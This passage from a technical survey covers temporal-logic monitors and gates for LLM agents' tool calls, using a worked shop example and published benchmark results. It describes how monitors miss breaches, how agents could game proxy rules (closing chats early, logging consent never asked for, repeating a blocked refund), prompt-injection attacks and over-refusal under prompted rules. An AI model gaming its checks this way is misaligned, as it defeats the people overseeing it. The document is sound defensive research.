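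The main problem is that small errors accumulate. Suppose the model wrongly flags 1% of calm messages, and a calm customer sends 50 messages in a session. If the errors are independent, the monitor raises a false alarm in about 39% of such sessions (1 − 0.99^50). Bringing this below 1% would require a model that wrongly flags only about one calm message in 5,000. To establish that rate with 95% confidence, the shop would have to test the model on about 15,000 calm messages without an error.

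Real breaches are rare, so false alarms can far outnumber real ones. Suppose the agent fails to hand over a distressed customer in five of 1,000 sessions, and the monitor catches all five. If the other 995 sessions also have 50 messages each, the monitor raises about 390 false alarms, so only about one alarm in 80 is real.

Errors are unlikely to be fully independent. If the model misreads a customer who always writes in capitals, it may flag every message from that customer and none from anyone else. With the same 1% error rate per message, the share of sessions with a false alarm can range from 1%, when errors are concentrated in this way, to 50%, when each affected session contains exactly one error. The shop therefore has to measure errors on whole sessions as well as on single messages.

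The effect of an error also depends on where the condition stands in the formula. In R7, `distressed` is on the left of the arrow, so a false detection causes a false alarm. Suppose another rule allows the agent to export a customer's data only after the customer has agreed, and a model detects agreement in the chat:

`ALWAYS FORALL c. (export(c) → ONCE agreed(c))`

Here a false detection hides a breach. With the same 1% error rate and 50 earlier messages, about 39% of the exports without agreement would pass the check. A consent box like the one on the foundation's form avoids the problem and is worth using instead of a model's judgement wherever customers will accept it.

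Requiring two flagged messages in a row reduces false alarms. If the model's errors are independent, the share of calm sessions with a false alarm drops from 39% to about 0.5%. But the monitor misses more real cases. If the model detects 80% of distressed messages and a customer sends three of them, the chance of missing the customer's distress rises from about 1% to 23%. The requirement also does little to prevent false alarms about a customer who writes in capitals, since the model would flag the second message for the same reason as the first.

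Herd, Kelly and Stolle (2026), in *Temporal Monitoring of Agent Beliefs Under Uncertainty with Subjective LTL*, propose a logic in which conditions do not have to be simply true or false. Each condition has a degree of belief, disbelief and uncertainty, and the three add up to 1. With r observations for the condition, s against it and the usual weight of 2 for prior uncertainty, they are

`belief = r/(r+s+2)`, `disbelief = s/(r+s+2)`, `uncertainty = 2/(r+s+2)`

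After one flagged message and no calm ones, the belief that the customer is distressed is 0.33, and the uncertainty is 0.67. After three flagged messages, the belief is 0.6 and the uncertainty is 0.4. The user chooses the thresholds at which the monitor reports a verdict, so a cautious shop could hand over at a lower level of belief than a busy one.

The method suits conditions that stay the same, such as whether the customer is a child. It is less suitable for distress, which can begin at any time. If the monitor adds up all the evidence, three distressed messages after 47 calm ones give a belief of only 0.06 that the customer is distressed. The shop would have to count only recent messages or choose another of the logic's rules for combining evidence. Herd and colleagues illustrate the logic with a simple example, so how much it would reduce errors in practice remains to be measured.

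For R7, a missed handover is worse than an unnecessary one, because it may leave a desperate customer with a machine, while an unnecessary one takes a few minutes of an employee's time. It therefore makes sense to let the model's flag trigger a handover, but to have a person read the conversation before counting a flag without a handover as a breach by the agent.

### Replacing a standard with a checkable proxy

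A proxy is a rule about logged events that stands in for a standard. Arfelt and colleagues used one for the GDPR's requirement to erase data "without undue delay". They set a limit of 30 days, based on a passage in the law's introduction that mentions a maximum of one month.

The case for proxies is strong when the standard concerns time or quantity. With a proxy, the agent's developers know in advance what the monitor will accept, and two customers with the same problem get the same treatment. A gate can also enforce some proxies before any harm occurs. A vague standard can protect nobody if no one has time to check it, and a shop with thousands of sessions a day may have to choose between checking all of them roughly and checking very few carefully.

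The argument against proxies is that a company can satisfy them without fulfilling the purpose of the rule. A company that could erase data in a minute but always waits until day 30 satisfies the formula, although the delay may well be undue. A company that logs a claim of legal basis for every record passes the check on lawful use, even if the claims are false. Proxies can also be too strict, as with the formula that would have required airlines to use their emergency contacts.

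The risk that an agent will follow only the letter of a rule is especially high if developers use the monitor's score to train or prompt it, because any behaviour that raises the score then counts as an improvement. The refusals that raised the pass rate in Elkoussy and Perez's test were a mild form of this. As a proxy for R7, a shop might require a handover whenever a customer asks for a person or complains three times. An agent could then score perfectly by closing conversations after the second complaint.

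Garg and colleagues' rule about Alice's request suggests a compromise, because it combines a proxy with a standard. The program enforces the 30-day limit, and a person judges whether an earlier reply was feasible. The shop can likewise keep "promptly" in the handbook next to a four-hour limit, so that meeting the limit does not excuse a needless delay.

It also has to check how well the proxy works by reading sessions that pass as well as those that fail, because any breaches the proxy misses will be in the sessions that pass. If employees read 200 randomly chosen sessions that passed the R7 proxy and find ten in which the agent should have handed over, the proxy is missing a breach in about 5% of the sessions it passes. Repeating this check after each change to the agent would show whether the agent is getting better at helping distressed customers or only at passing the test.

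## Recording a trace that the rules can be checked against

Unlike R7, rules R1 to R6 depend on facts that the shop's systems could log. The formulas show which facts those are, so it makes sense to write the formulas before designing the log.

### Deriving the fields from the formulas

Harvan, Basin and colleagues (2013), in *Checking System Compliance by Slicing and Monitoring Logs*, use the rule that a remote login to a computer may last at most 24 hours:

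`ALWAYS FORALL c, s. (login(c,s) → EVENTUALLY[0,24] logout(c,s))`

The rule refers to two events, so the log needs entries for both logins and logouts. The variables c and s occur in both events, so each entry needs the computer's name and the session number, along with a timestamp for checking the time window. If logout entries had no session number, a monitor could not determine which of two sessions on the same computer had ended. Harvan and colleagues checked other rules, on system updates and access to sensitive resources, against two years of logs from more than 35,000 computers.

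The shop's rules can be read in the same way. All of them also need the order of events.

| Rule | Events | Fields that link them | Other fields |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | `verify`, `open` | Customer | Order's owner |
| R2 | `approve`, `refund` | Order | Amount |
| R3 | `refund`, `confirm` | Customer, order | Clock time, refund number |
| R4 | `complaint`, `answer`, `end` | Complaint number | None |
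| R5 | `refund` | Customer | Amount, clock time, refund number |
| R6 | `refund`, `paid_with`, `gift_card` | Order, customer, payment method | None |

The log also has to separate proposed calls from completed ones, because R5 should add up only the refunds that went through.

Missing entries, like a language model's misjudgements, can cause either kind of error. Under R2, a missing approval raises a false alarm, while a missing refund can hide a breach. The shop's trace contains no `answer` event, but k1 may still have been answered if the email system doesn't log every answer.

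### Five rules tested on existing recordings

Kekatos and colleagues examined whether existing recordings of agents contain enough information for such rules. They ran no agents themselves and used three published collections:

- **AgentDojo:** 6,899 runs in which GPT-4o does banking, travel and office tasks. Most include an attempt to trick the agent into a harmful action.
- **STAC:** 483 chains of calls that look harmless one at a time but end in a harmful action.
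- **R-Judge:** 571 agent runs, 301 of them unsafe and 270 safe.

GPT-4o dates from 2024, so its results are a poor guide to how current agents behave. They are still useful for judging the recordings, because the benchmark's design determines which fields each run contains.

The team wrote five generic rules, each requiring approval before a risky kind of action. The first is

`ALWAYS (destructive → ONCE approved)`

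The others cover switching off protections, making payments, sending data out and changing device settings.

| Collection | Harmful runs flagged | Harmless runs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | 1,354 of 1,931 successful attacks (70.1%) | 36 of 123 (29.3%) |
| STAC | 347 of 483 (71.8%) | No harmless runs |
| R-Judge | 71 of 301 (23.6%) | 44 of 270 (16.3%) |

According to the paper's abstract, an unmodified copy of MonPoly checked all three collections. The methods section describes using MonPoly only on STAC, where it and the team's own checker flagged the same 347 chains. The rates for the other two collections therefore probably come from the team's checker. The low rate for R-Judge is unsurprising, because most of its unsafe runs involve harmful text, such as bad advice, which rules about tool calls cannot detect.

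The higher rates provide little evidence about temporal logic. None of the AgentDojo runs contained an explicit approval, and only six STAC chains and two R-Judge runs did. Without approvals, `ONCE approved` is always false, and the rule reduces to `ALWAYS (NOT destructive)`. A list of risky tools would have flagged the same AgentDojo runs.

Such a list cannot distinguish a harmful payment from one the user wants. In AgentDojo's banking tasks, the rules flagged 97.4% of successful attacks but also 79.2% of harmless runs, because payments are a normal part of the job. In the travel tasks, which involve few payments or messages, they flagged only 16.5% of successful attacks and 11.1% of harmless runs. Kekatos and colleagues consider the generic rules suitable for choosing runs for human review, but not for blocking calls.

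In 52.4% of the successful attacks, a rule fired before the final harmful call. This figure overstates how much warning the rules gave, since a rule that flags every unapproved payment may have fired on an earlier, legitimate payment.

Because the recordings have no timestamps, the team had to write its own logs to test time windows. In one log, MonPoly accepted a data export made 12 hours after the user's consent and rejected another made after 48 hours, as a 24-hour rule required. This confirms that the time windows work as intended, but doesn't show whether they would catch breaches in real work.

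### Linking the rules to data

Some AgentDojo recordings do contain data that a rule can use. For the banking tasks, Kekatos and colleagues replaced the generic payment rule with one that allows transfers to anyone who already appears in the account's records:

`ALWAYS FORALL p. (transfer(p) → ONCE known_payee(p))`

The false alarm rate fell from 44.0% to 24.0%, while detection of successful attacks fell from 79.2% to 70.0%. A similar rule for emails, which allowed known contacts, reduced false alarms from 15.2% to 10.9% and detection from 42.5% to 39.2%. These rules use the history of the run, so a list of risky tools could not produce the same results.

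The size of the banking gain is uncertain because there were only 25 harmless runs, and the new rule cleared five of them. Across the 22 models in AgentDojo's recordings, the median drop in false alarms was 8 percentage points, so GPT-4o's 20-point drop is unusually large.

A rule is only as reliable as the source of the fields it uses. Accepting only values returned by the agent's own lookups made these rules more robust without missing more violations or adding false alarms.

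### Errors in the event mapping

The event mapping has to assign each tool to a class before any rule can apply. Kekatos and colleagues use a mapping that matches keywords in tool names, so a name that contains `delete` or `cancel` counts as destructive. To measure its accuracy, they labelled 54 tool names by hand without looking at the monitor's results. The mapping matched the hand labels for 47 (87%). It was least complete for tools that send data out, where it missed two out of six.

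More seriously, in an earlier version the keyword `ack`, meant for "acknowledge", also matched the end of "slack" in names such as `invite_user_to_slack`. As a result, 595 calls counted as approvals, and each one stopped the rules from reporting violations for the rest of its run. Another keyword, `transaction`, made a lookup of past transactions count as a payment. Correcting these and similar errors raised detection from 61.6% to 70.1% and lowered false alarms from 31.7% to 29.3%.

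A more accurate mapping can produce more false alarms. When the team used the hand labels for the 54 tools, detection rose to 79.9%, but false alarms also rose, to 43.9%. The keyword mapping had missed some risky tools, and the generic rules flag almost every use of a risky tool, harmful or not.

A mapping should report every tool name it does not recognise, and ignore only those that someone has marked as irrelevant. If it silently drops unrecognised calls, unchecked actions look compliant. The STAC chains that went unflagged included calendar changes and edits to spam filters, which belonged to none of the five classes.

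In Cui and colleagues' system, the agents' messages and tool calls already have fixed fields, so there is no need to guess from names. A program checks these fields, returns a faulty message to the agent for correction, and converts a valid one directly into a timestamped event. A message to three agents becomes three events, so a rule can block one recipient without blocking the others. Similarly, a list of patients becomes one event per patient.

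This removes errors in reading the log, but somebody still has to decide what each tool's action means. If a shop has both `refund` and `store_credit`, for example, the rule's owner has to say whether R5 covers both.

### Recordings that contain approvals

The lack of approvals might mean that agents rarely get permission, or that these benchmarks give users no chance to grant it. To find out, Kekatos and colleagues searched 1,980 recorded runs of τ-bench, a benchmark of simulated airline and retail customer support. Its policy requires the agent to get the customer's confirmation before changing anything.

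In 52.5% of these runs, the customer explicitly gave permission before the change, compared with 0.6% in STAC. The design of the conversations explains much of the difference. An AgentDojo run has one user message, at the start, so the user cannot respond to anything the agent proposes. A τ-bench run has seven user messages on average.

About 89% of the τ-bench runs included a change, so the search found no earlier permission in roughly two in five of those runs. The agent may not have asked, or the customer may have agreed in words the search did not cover.

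Even τ-bench has no tool that records an approval. The customer gives permission in a message, so a monitor would have to interpret "yes, go ahead" and work out which change it refers to. The shop's approval system avoids this problem by logging which manager approved which order.

The benchmark has no attack labels either, so Kekatos and colleagues could not measure detection on it. They recommend creating a benchmark that combines τ-bench's conversations with AgentDojo's labelled attacks.

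### Twelve fields for each event

Kekatos and colleagues also propose a minimum set of twelve fields for future recordings. The shop could fill them in as follows for the $620 refund at hour 3.

| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| `timestamp` | Hour 3 |
| `actor` | The support agent |
| `tool` | `refund` |
| `action` | Payment |
| `object` | Order o41 |
| `recipient` | Customer c7 |
| `source` | The order record that names c7 |
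| `approval_id` | The number of m3's approval |
| `session_id` | The number of the support session |
| `state_before` | Nothing refunded on o41 |
| `state_after` | $620 refunded on o41 |
| `trust_domain` | The shop's own systems |

The three collections already record the tool and action, and some runs also identify the object or recipient. None records timestamps or the state before and after a call. Kekatos and colleagues argue that adding the missing fields would take little extra work, because the software that runs the agent has this information when the agent makes a call. The two state fields may be an exception, since they can require extra database queries.

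The list is a useful starting point, but it has no field for the amount, which the shop's rules R2 and R5 need, so the log should also keep each call's arguments. R5 also needs a refund number.

A field can also exist without being useful. For example, `approval_id` stays empty if users never get a chance to approve anything. If the agent fills it in, the monitor still has to find the matching entry from the approval system.

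### Missing and conflicting entries

Suppose the approval system's log has a gap between hours 4 and 5. At hour 6 the agent refunds $700 for o58, and the log contains no approval for it. An ordinary monitor reports a violation of R2, although a manager may have approved the refund during the gap.

The monitor for delayed and lost messages by Basin and colleagues uses the value "unknown" in such cases. It combines this value with the others as follows:

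- `false AND unknown` is false, and `true AND unknown` is unknown.
- `true OR unknown` is true, and `false OR unknown` is unknown.
- `NOT unknown` is unknown.

Under these rules, the verdict on R2 for o58 is unknown. The refund for o41 still complies, because the log contains its approval at hour 2 and the missing entries can't change that. If the shop later recovers those entries, the monitor can settle the verdict for o58. Recovering entries never reverses a verdict that was already true or false.

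The same reasoning applies to a gap in the payment log. The agent has already refunded c7 more than $1,000, so a missing refund could only make that breach of R5 worse. But the recorded total of $700 for c9 would no longer show that the agent had complied.

The monitor can use "unknown" correctly only if it can detect missing entries. Basin and colleagues suggest attaching a sequence number to each action, so that a jump from 17 to 19 shows that an entry was lost. Without these numbers, the monitor can't distinguish a broken logger from a period with no activity. If the latest entry is lost, the gap appears only when the next entry arrives, so each system should also log a regular signal that it is still running.

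Extra knowledge about the system can sometimes settle an unknown verdict. *Symbolic Runtime Verification for Monitoring under Uncertainties and Assumptions*, by Kallwies, Leucker and Sánchez, describes a monitor that uses assumptions stated by users to give more precise verdicts. If the shop knows that no manager was working between hours 4 and 5, the gap cannot contain an approval, and the refund for o58 is a violation. A false assumption can make the verdict wrong, so the monitor should report which assumptions it used.

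Two logs may also contradict each other. For example, the payment system may show a refund that is missing from the accounts. The simplest solution is to choose one authoritative source for each kind of event. If neither source is clearly better, the monitor can treat the disputed event as unknown and report the disagreement.

A shop that prefers false alarms to missed breaches can treat the two sides of a rule differently. For R2, it would count a refund if either log contains it, but an approval only if both do.

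### Several agents acting at once

Every formula so far assumes that events have a single order. Basin, Gras and colleagues point out in *Scalable Online Monitoring of Distributed Systems* that such an order is often unavailable when a system runs on several machines. If there are several agents, the one making the next decision may also be unaware of an earlier event in the log, even if every clock is accurate.

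Bollig (2026), in *Causal Past Logic for Runtime Verification of Distributed LLM Agent Workflows*, gives an example from software development. A testing agent checks a proposed change to a program, and a merging agent decides whether to add the change to the main version. The events happen in this order:

1. The change passes its required tests, and the testing agent sends the result to the merging agent.
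2. A further test fails, and the testing agent sends a second message.
3. The merging agent, which has received only the first message, merges the change.

A monitor that reads a combined log finds that a test failed before the merge and reports a violation, even though the merging agent acted correctly on the information it had.

Causal Past Logic evaluates a rule using only the events that an agent could know about. These are its own earlier events and any that it could have learned of through a message or a chain of messages. In the notation used here, `AT tester p` means that p is true at the testing agent's latest event known in this way. The condition for merging is then

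`AT tester ((NOT failed AND NOT pending) SINCE passed)`

Here `passed`, `failed` and `pending` describe the current test status. The status becomes `pending` when a new round of tests begins, so a pass from an earlier round does not count. A separate condition checks that the tested version is the one the agent is about to merge. Without this condition, a pass could justify merging a change that somebody edited after the tests ran.

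To evaluate the condition, each agent keeps a table with three kinds of information about every agent:

- how many of that agent's events it knows about
- which parts of the formulas were true at the latest of those events
- the values that the formulas compare, such as the version number

Every message carries a copy of the sender's table. Suppose the merging agent's entry for the testing agent covers five events, and a message arrives with an entry that covers seven. The merging agent replaces its entry with the newer one. If an older message covering only six events arrives later, the merging agent keeps its current entry. Bollig proved that this method always gives the verdict that the logic defines, and checked the proof in Lean, a proof assistant.

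Monitoring adds little overhead when there are only a few agents. In a code-review example with four agents, the monitor added 1.2 KB to each message and took at most 0.072 ms per event, which is negligible next to the time a language model takes to write a message. In a separate test with a fixed formula, the extra data grew from 1.1 KB per message with 2 agents to 17 KB with 32, which could matter in a large system with frequent messages.

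The position of AT in a formula determines which agent's history SINCE is evaluated over. When Bollig asked a coding agent to write such conditions, it placed SINCE outside AT in one attempt, so the formula checked the wrong agent's history. The coding agent found the mistake through its own tests and corrected the formula.

The right reading depends on what the verdict is for. Suppose a manager withdraws an approval, but the refund agent pays before the message arrives. To judge whether the refund agent acted properly, the shop should use only what that agent could have known. To find out whether money went out without a valid approval, it should use the combined log. A gate on payments should check the approval system directly instead of relying on messages between agents.

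A later audit can use both readings only if the log records when each agent sent or received a message, with a message number to match each sending to its receipt. The twelve-field list has no such number, so an organization with several agents would have to add one.

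## Blocking tool calls and scoring recorded runs

With a good log, a monitor can report that the agent refunded $700 for o58 without a manager's approval, but by then the customer has the money. A gate that checks each call before the tool runs could have stopped the refund, but it could not have made the agent answer complaint k1, because there was no call to block.

### What a gate can enforce

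Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* characterises the rules that a mechanism can enforce by monitoring a program as it runs. The monitor's only response is to halt the program when its next step would break the rule. Basin (2012) summarises the result as showing that such monitors can enforce only safety rules. This is because a monitor must halt the program at a particular step, and only a safety rule guarantees that every breach occurs at a particular step.

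Halting is a drastic response because it also stops actions that other rules require. Ending the session at hour 6 would have enforced R2 by preventing the o58 refund, but it would have led to a breach of R3 because the agent would not have sent the o41 confirmation at hour 20. Edit automata, a later kind of monitor, can suppress a single action while the program carries on, or insert an action that the program did not take. This lets them enforce some rules that are not safety rules.

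A halting monitor also cannot enforce some safety rules. R3 is a safety rule over endless traces, but halting the agent as the deadline approaches does not confirm the refund, and no monitor can keep the deadline from passing. Whether a monitor can enforce a rule therefore depends on which events the monitor controls and which it can only observe.

*Towards an Enforceable GDPR Specification* uses three labels for the events in an MFOTL formula. An event is observable if the system reports it to the enforcer, suppressable if the enforcer can prevent it, and causable if the enforcer can make it happen. The enforcer can act in response to an event or without one, for example when a deadline is near. A rule is enforceable if some enforcer can guarantee compliance, and transparently enforceable if the enforcer can guarantee it by intervening only when the rule would otherwise be broken.

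The second definition excludes useless solutions. For example, an enforcer that blocks every refund guarantees R3, because no refund is ever made without confirmation, but it is not transparent.

The table takes each rule on its own and assumes that closing order o58 ends c9's case.

| Rule | What the gate does | Effect on the shop's trace |
|---|---|---|
| R2 | Suppresses the refund | Blocks the $700 refund for o58 at hour 6 |
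| R3 | Causes the confirmation, or reminds the agent | Sends the o58 confirmation by hour 30 |
| R4 | Suppresses the closing of the case | Blocks `close(o58)` at hour 31 until k1 has an answer |

R2 is transparently enforceable because the gate blocks only refunds that lack an approval. For R3, the enforcer can send the confirmation shortly before the deadline if it is a standard email, but if only the agent can write it, the enforcer can only remind the agent. For R4, the gate can keep a case open, but it cannot write a sensible answer. An automatic "we have received your complaint" would satisfy the formula if the event mapping counted it as an answer, but the handbook probably requires more than an acknowledgment.

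These labels have to match how the shop's software works. If the agent can also reach the payment system through a script, refunds are not suppressable, and blocking the `refund` tool does not enforce the rule. A tool called WhyEnf takes the formula and the labels, checks whether the rule belongs to a class known to be enforceable and, if so, enforces it. If the check fails, the paper suggests giving the enforcer control over more events before considering a change to the rule.

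### Checking a call while the model writes it

Agent-C, the system by Kamath and colleagues, works inside the model's generation of a call. Its rules use words such as Before and After. R2, for example, would be a Before rule, with a condition that the two order numbers match. Each call goes through four steps:

1. The model generates the name of a tool and its arguments.
2. Agent-C looks up any database facts that the rules need.
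3. It adds the proposed call to the trace, translates the trace and the rules into first-order logic, and uses a solver, Z3, to check whether any continuation satisfies the rules.
4. If one does, the tool runs. If not, Agent-C discards the call and has the model generate another.

With an open-weight model, Agent-C can delete just the text of the rejected call and resume from there. Providers of closed models do not expose the probabilities this requires, so Agent-C has to prompt those models again from the start. After a fixed number of failures, it records an error message that the model reads before its next step.

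No algorithm can perform the look-ahead in step 3 correctly for every rule that involves arithmetic, so Agent-C accepts a call only if the solver finds that a continuation exists. If the solver reaches its two-minute limit, Agent-C rejects the call, even though it may have been harmless.

Kamath and colleagues prove that every call Agent-C allows keeps the trace compliant, meaning that some continuation still satisfies the rules. The agent can still fail to carry out a duty. If the model tries to end a session while an After rule still requires a call, Agent-C ends the session with an error status, and the required call is never made.

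The main test used 165 ordinary retail and airline tasks from τ-bench. Kamath and colleagues added 34 tasks in which a simulated customer pushes for something forbidden, such as cancelling somebody else's order.

| Measure | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Conformance, all 199 tasks | 77.4% → 100% | 83.7% → 100% |
| Conformance, ordinary tasks only | 86% → 100% | 86% → 100% |
| Success on ordinary tasks | 66.1% → 69.3% | 61.0% → 64.3% |

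The success figures come from the conference version by Kamath and colleagues. An earlier abstract gives higher figures, 71.8% to 75.2% for Claude and 66.1% to 70.6% for GPT-5, but the newer ones match the detailed results. Success means completing the task without breaking a rule, so some of the gain may come from runs that previously reached the right outcome in a forbidden way. The gain is still good evidence that the gate did not hinder ordinary work. Both models date from 2025, and newer models may need fewer corrections.

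The 100% means the traces conformed to the formulas as written. The proof predicts this figure, so it confirms that the software works but is not evidence that the formulas express the policy. The gift-card rule described earlier, for example, is looser than the policy it represents. Some changes also need the customer's explicit agreement, so Kamath and colleagues gave the agent an extra tool, `action_confirmed`, to record that agreement in the trace. An agent that calls this tool without asking the customer satisfies the formula but breaks the policy.

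Smaller models gained more. On the ordinary retail tasks, the open-weight Qwen3-32B's conformance rose from 38% to 100%, and its success rate rose from 26% to 53%. Its average time per task across both domains increased from 333 to 480 seconds. Prompting again from the start worked less well than deleting the rejected text. In a retail test with the smaller Qwen3-8B, prompting again had a success rate of 37%, compared with 42% for deletion, and produced 257 tokens of rejected text per run, compared with about 18.

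### A gate outside the model

ContrAgent, the system by Xiao and colleagues, intercepts each tool call once the model has written it and runs it through one small checker per rule, so it needs no access to the model's text generation. If a rule forbids the call, ContrAgent can block it, redirect it to a safer alternative or pass it to a person. It then sends the agent a message with the rule, an explanation of the problem and, where possible, a suggested next step, such as checking the refund policy first.

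ContrAgent also handles duties. If a rule requires a particular call immediately after another, the gate prompts the agent to make that call and rejects anything else. If a duty has no deadline, the gate waits until the end of the session, then lists any outstanding duties and prompts the agent to fulfill them. If the agent still doesn't, the session fails.

Xiao and colleagues tested the gate on SOPBench, which covers seven customer service domains, from banks to hotels. They gave the agent, Gemini 2.5 Flash, 40 tasks in each domain. Every task comes with an explicit operating procedure, and some tasks involve requests that the procedure forbids. In the table, "success" is the share of permitted tasks that the agent completed, and "safety" is the share of forbidden tasks that it did not carry out.

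| Setting | Success | Safety | Extra time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rules | 91% | 32% | – |
| Rules in the prompt | 64% | 94% | 0.9 s |
| A second model judges each call | 24% | 98% | 1.3 s |
| ContrAgent | 90% | 98% | 0.1 s |

Rules in the prompt made the agent refuse many permitted requests, and the judging model blocked most of them. The problem grew worse as procedures got longer. On tasks with one or two constraints, the agent with rules in its prompt completed 87% of permitted requests. With ten or more constraints, it completed 18%, while ContrAgent's success rate never fell below 77%. A weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, reached 45% safety with the rules in its prompt and 98% with the gate, but its success rate with the gate was 68%.

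The comparison may overstate how much ContrAgent would help in practice. Two of its three authors, Xiao and Liu, work with Sponsio Labs, whose open-source software was the starting point for ContrAgent. The benchmark supplies its procedures as explicit trees of conditions, so the test largely skips the difficult step of interpreting a handbook. The unguarded agent had never seen the procedure, so its 32% is a low baseline. Most companies would put the rules in the prompt and also use a gate, a combination the comparison does not include.

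The 98% also depends on which runs are checked. When Xiao and colleagues replayed 5,435 recorded SOPBench runs in which models had done something forbidden, the same set of rules caught only 75%. They attribute the misses to requirements that no rule covered. The rules wrongly flagged less than 1% of safe runs for 19 of the 23 models, and at most 4.5% for any model.

ContrAgent reduced the success rate of recorded AgentDojo attacks against 22 models from 18.0% to 5.3%. Its rules block an action if its target, such as a recipient, came from a tool's output and is not on a list of legitimate targets for the task. Xiao and colleagues took that list partly from the benchmark's reference solutions, which a company would not have. About 82% of the attacks that still succeeded involved no malicious call. Some only distracted the agent, and others appeared in the text of its reply.

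The checks take almost no time. On SOPBench, with 38 to 65 rules, the median delay was 0.1 ms per call. On τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench, checking 43 rules took 0.6 ms, and 99% of checks finished within 1.4 ms. The table shows an extra 0.1 seconds per task, which is far longer than the checks take, so most of it probably comes from the agent's response to a blocked call.

### Two other gates, and a line of ordinary code

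FORGE, by Palumbo and colleagues, uses the database language Datalog. Its one-line approval rule denies a protected call if no approval exists. FORGE differs from a temporal formula mainly because it records which events influenced which others. Suppose an agent reads a supplier's document containing a hidden instruction, then opens a confidential file and tries to email an outsider. FORGE blocks the email because both the untrusted document and the confidential file influenced it. It would let the agent send the outsider a public price list if no confidential data had influenced the email. A formula with ONCE could test only whether the agent had opened a confidential file earlier.

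FORGE checks an action against past events. Xiao and colleagues point out that its rules can require an earlier approval but not a later confirmation. It therefore suits R2 but not R3.

Maris, by Cui and colleagues, uses MonPoly to check messages in multi-agent systems before they are delivered. It can block a message or mask a single field and let the rest through. In tests on healthcare, supply-chain and travel tasks, with some agents or tools under an attacker's control, Maris reduced the attack success rate to zero and added an average delay of 4.87%. As with Agent-C, the result covers only breaches that someone had written a rule against.

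For many workplace rules, none of this machinery is necessary. If the payment service keeps a set of approved orders, one line enforces R2:

`if amount > 500 and order not in approved: block`

Like the monitor, this code stores information about past events, and it also covers refunds paid by employees and other programs. R1 needs a similar set of verified customers, and R5 needs a running total for each customer. For a few rules about past events in a single service, such code works as well as a temporal monitor, and more people can maintain it.

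Temporal logic formulas become more useful when rules involve deadlines and duties, or when the same rule has to both block tool calls and score recorded runs. They also let software search a large rulebook for conflicts, which is much harder when the conditions are scattered through program code.

The experiments provide little evidence about this choice. Xiao and colleagues constructed four violations in which each call looks legitimate on its own, and showed that a guard without memory misses all four. But a counter and a few stored flags would catch them too. Kamath and colleagues compared Agent-C with AgentSpec, a system of triggers and conditions. AgentSpec reached 84% conformance on the ordinary retail tasks with Qwen3-32B, but it cannot look up facts in the tools' databases, so the gap between the two systems may be due more to missing data than to temporal operators.

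### A weighted compliance score

A gate gives a verdict on each call. To compare agents, or two versions of the same agent, developers usually want a number for each run. AgentLTL, by Elkoussy and Perez, gives each rule a weight and calculates

`score = 1 − (weight of violated rules) / (weight of all rules)`

Suppose the shop gives R1, R2 and R5 a weight of 4 each, R3 a weight of 2 and R4 a weight of 1, for a total of 15. An agent that omits a confirmation and leaves a complaint unanswered scores 1 − 3/15 = 0.80. An agent whose only mistake is paying $5,000 without approval scores 1 − 4/15 = 0.73. The second agent's mistake is far worse, but the scores are only 0.07 apart.

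The formula also counts each rule as either satisfied or violated, so fifty unapproved refunds lower the score no more than one does. It gives full credit for vacuous passes too. In a session without refunds, the agent automatically gets the 10 points for R2, R3 and R5, so it scores at least 0.67 however badly it handles the rest. Scores are therefore comparable only between runs with similar tasks.

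Elkoussy and Perez chose their own weights so that one early arithmetic mistake would not ruin the whole score. Getting the overall order of calls right has a weight of 4, and getting every argument exactly right has a weight of 1. But they score the order of pairs of calls separately, with a weight of 3. One mistake usually breaks both ordering rules, so it lowers the score twice.

### Warnings and forced stops

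The same rules can intervene during a run. AgentLTL has four levels of severity:

- **Tolerate:** log the breach and continue.
- **Block and warn:** block the call and tell the agent why. If the agent immediately repeats exactly the same call, let it through.
- **Soft block:** block the call every time, and end the run after a set number of blocked calls.
- **Hard stop:** end the run at the first breach.

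Elkoussy and Perez tested the middle two on seven models, with 360 runs per model in each setting. In these artificial tasks, the agent had to follow a written procedure, such as a loop with branches, using tools that do simple arithmetic. In the soft-block setting, the run ended after three breaches of the same rule. The table gives the average compliance scores.

| Model | No intervention | Block and warn | Soft block |
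|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-26B | 0.62 | 0.72 | 0.62 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.79 | 0.96 | 0.88 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 0.87 | 0.83 | 0.80 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.60 | 0.87 | 0.53 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.94 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.74 | 0.82 | 0.74 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 0.83 | 0.89 | 0.72 |
| Average | 0.76 | 0.86 | 0.75 |

Warnings helped five of the seven models, and the other two were already the best without them. Forced stops gave the lowest score for three models. (The paper's text gives four, but its figures show three.) An agent that has to stop early cannot correct its mistake and misses every later step the procedure required. Warnings raised the share of correct answers by only about two percentage points, so an agent can follow the procedure more closely and still often get the answer wrong.

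Despite these results, "block and warn" is the wrong setting for a payment, because an agent subject to R2 could pay any unapproved refund by proposing it twice. Agents rarely repeated a blocked call in this test, but a customer trying to cheat the shop may well persuade one to try again. A rule like R2 needs a gate that blocks the call every time and gives an explanation that lets the agent continue with something else. ContrAgent works this way, which may be why it kept the success rate on SOPBench almost unchanged.

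Stopping a run can cause harm. If a forced stop ends the session after the agent has cancelled an order but before it refunds the customer, the customer has neither the goods nor the money. Elkoussy and Perez warn about such half-finished transactions and conclude that the right response, such as undoing earlier steps or calling a person, depends on the task.

### Training an agent on the score

Because the score rises gradually as an agent breaks fewer rules, developers can also use it as a reward in training. Elkoussy and Perez trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, this way. The compliance score made up half of the reward, while answer correctness and similarity to a reference run made up a quarter each.

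On the full benchmark, the share of correct answers rose from 13% to 57%, and the compliance score rose from 0.56 to 0.78. The average number of tool calls fell from 50 to 9, because the untrained model had been calling tools repeatedly without making progress. On procedures with no counterpart in the training data, correct answers rose from 13% to 47%, so the model had learned more than a fixed list of sequences.

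The experiment does not show how much of this came from the compliance score, since the other half of the reward also favoured correct runs. It used one small model and procedures with a single correct sequence of calls. In an office, such training would carry the risk described earlier for proxies, that the agent learns to satisfy the formulas without following the handbook.

### When one minor rule decides the score

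Xiao and colleagues also used ContrAgent to score 4,464 recorded runs of τ²-bench, in which four models each attempted every task four times. The first figure in each cell is the share of tasks where all four attempts reached the right outcome. The second is the share where all four also broke none of the library's 37 rules.

| Model | Retail | Airline | Telecom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 | 60% → 0% | 36% → 0% | 25% → 0% |
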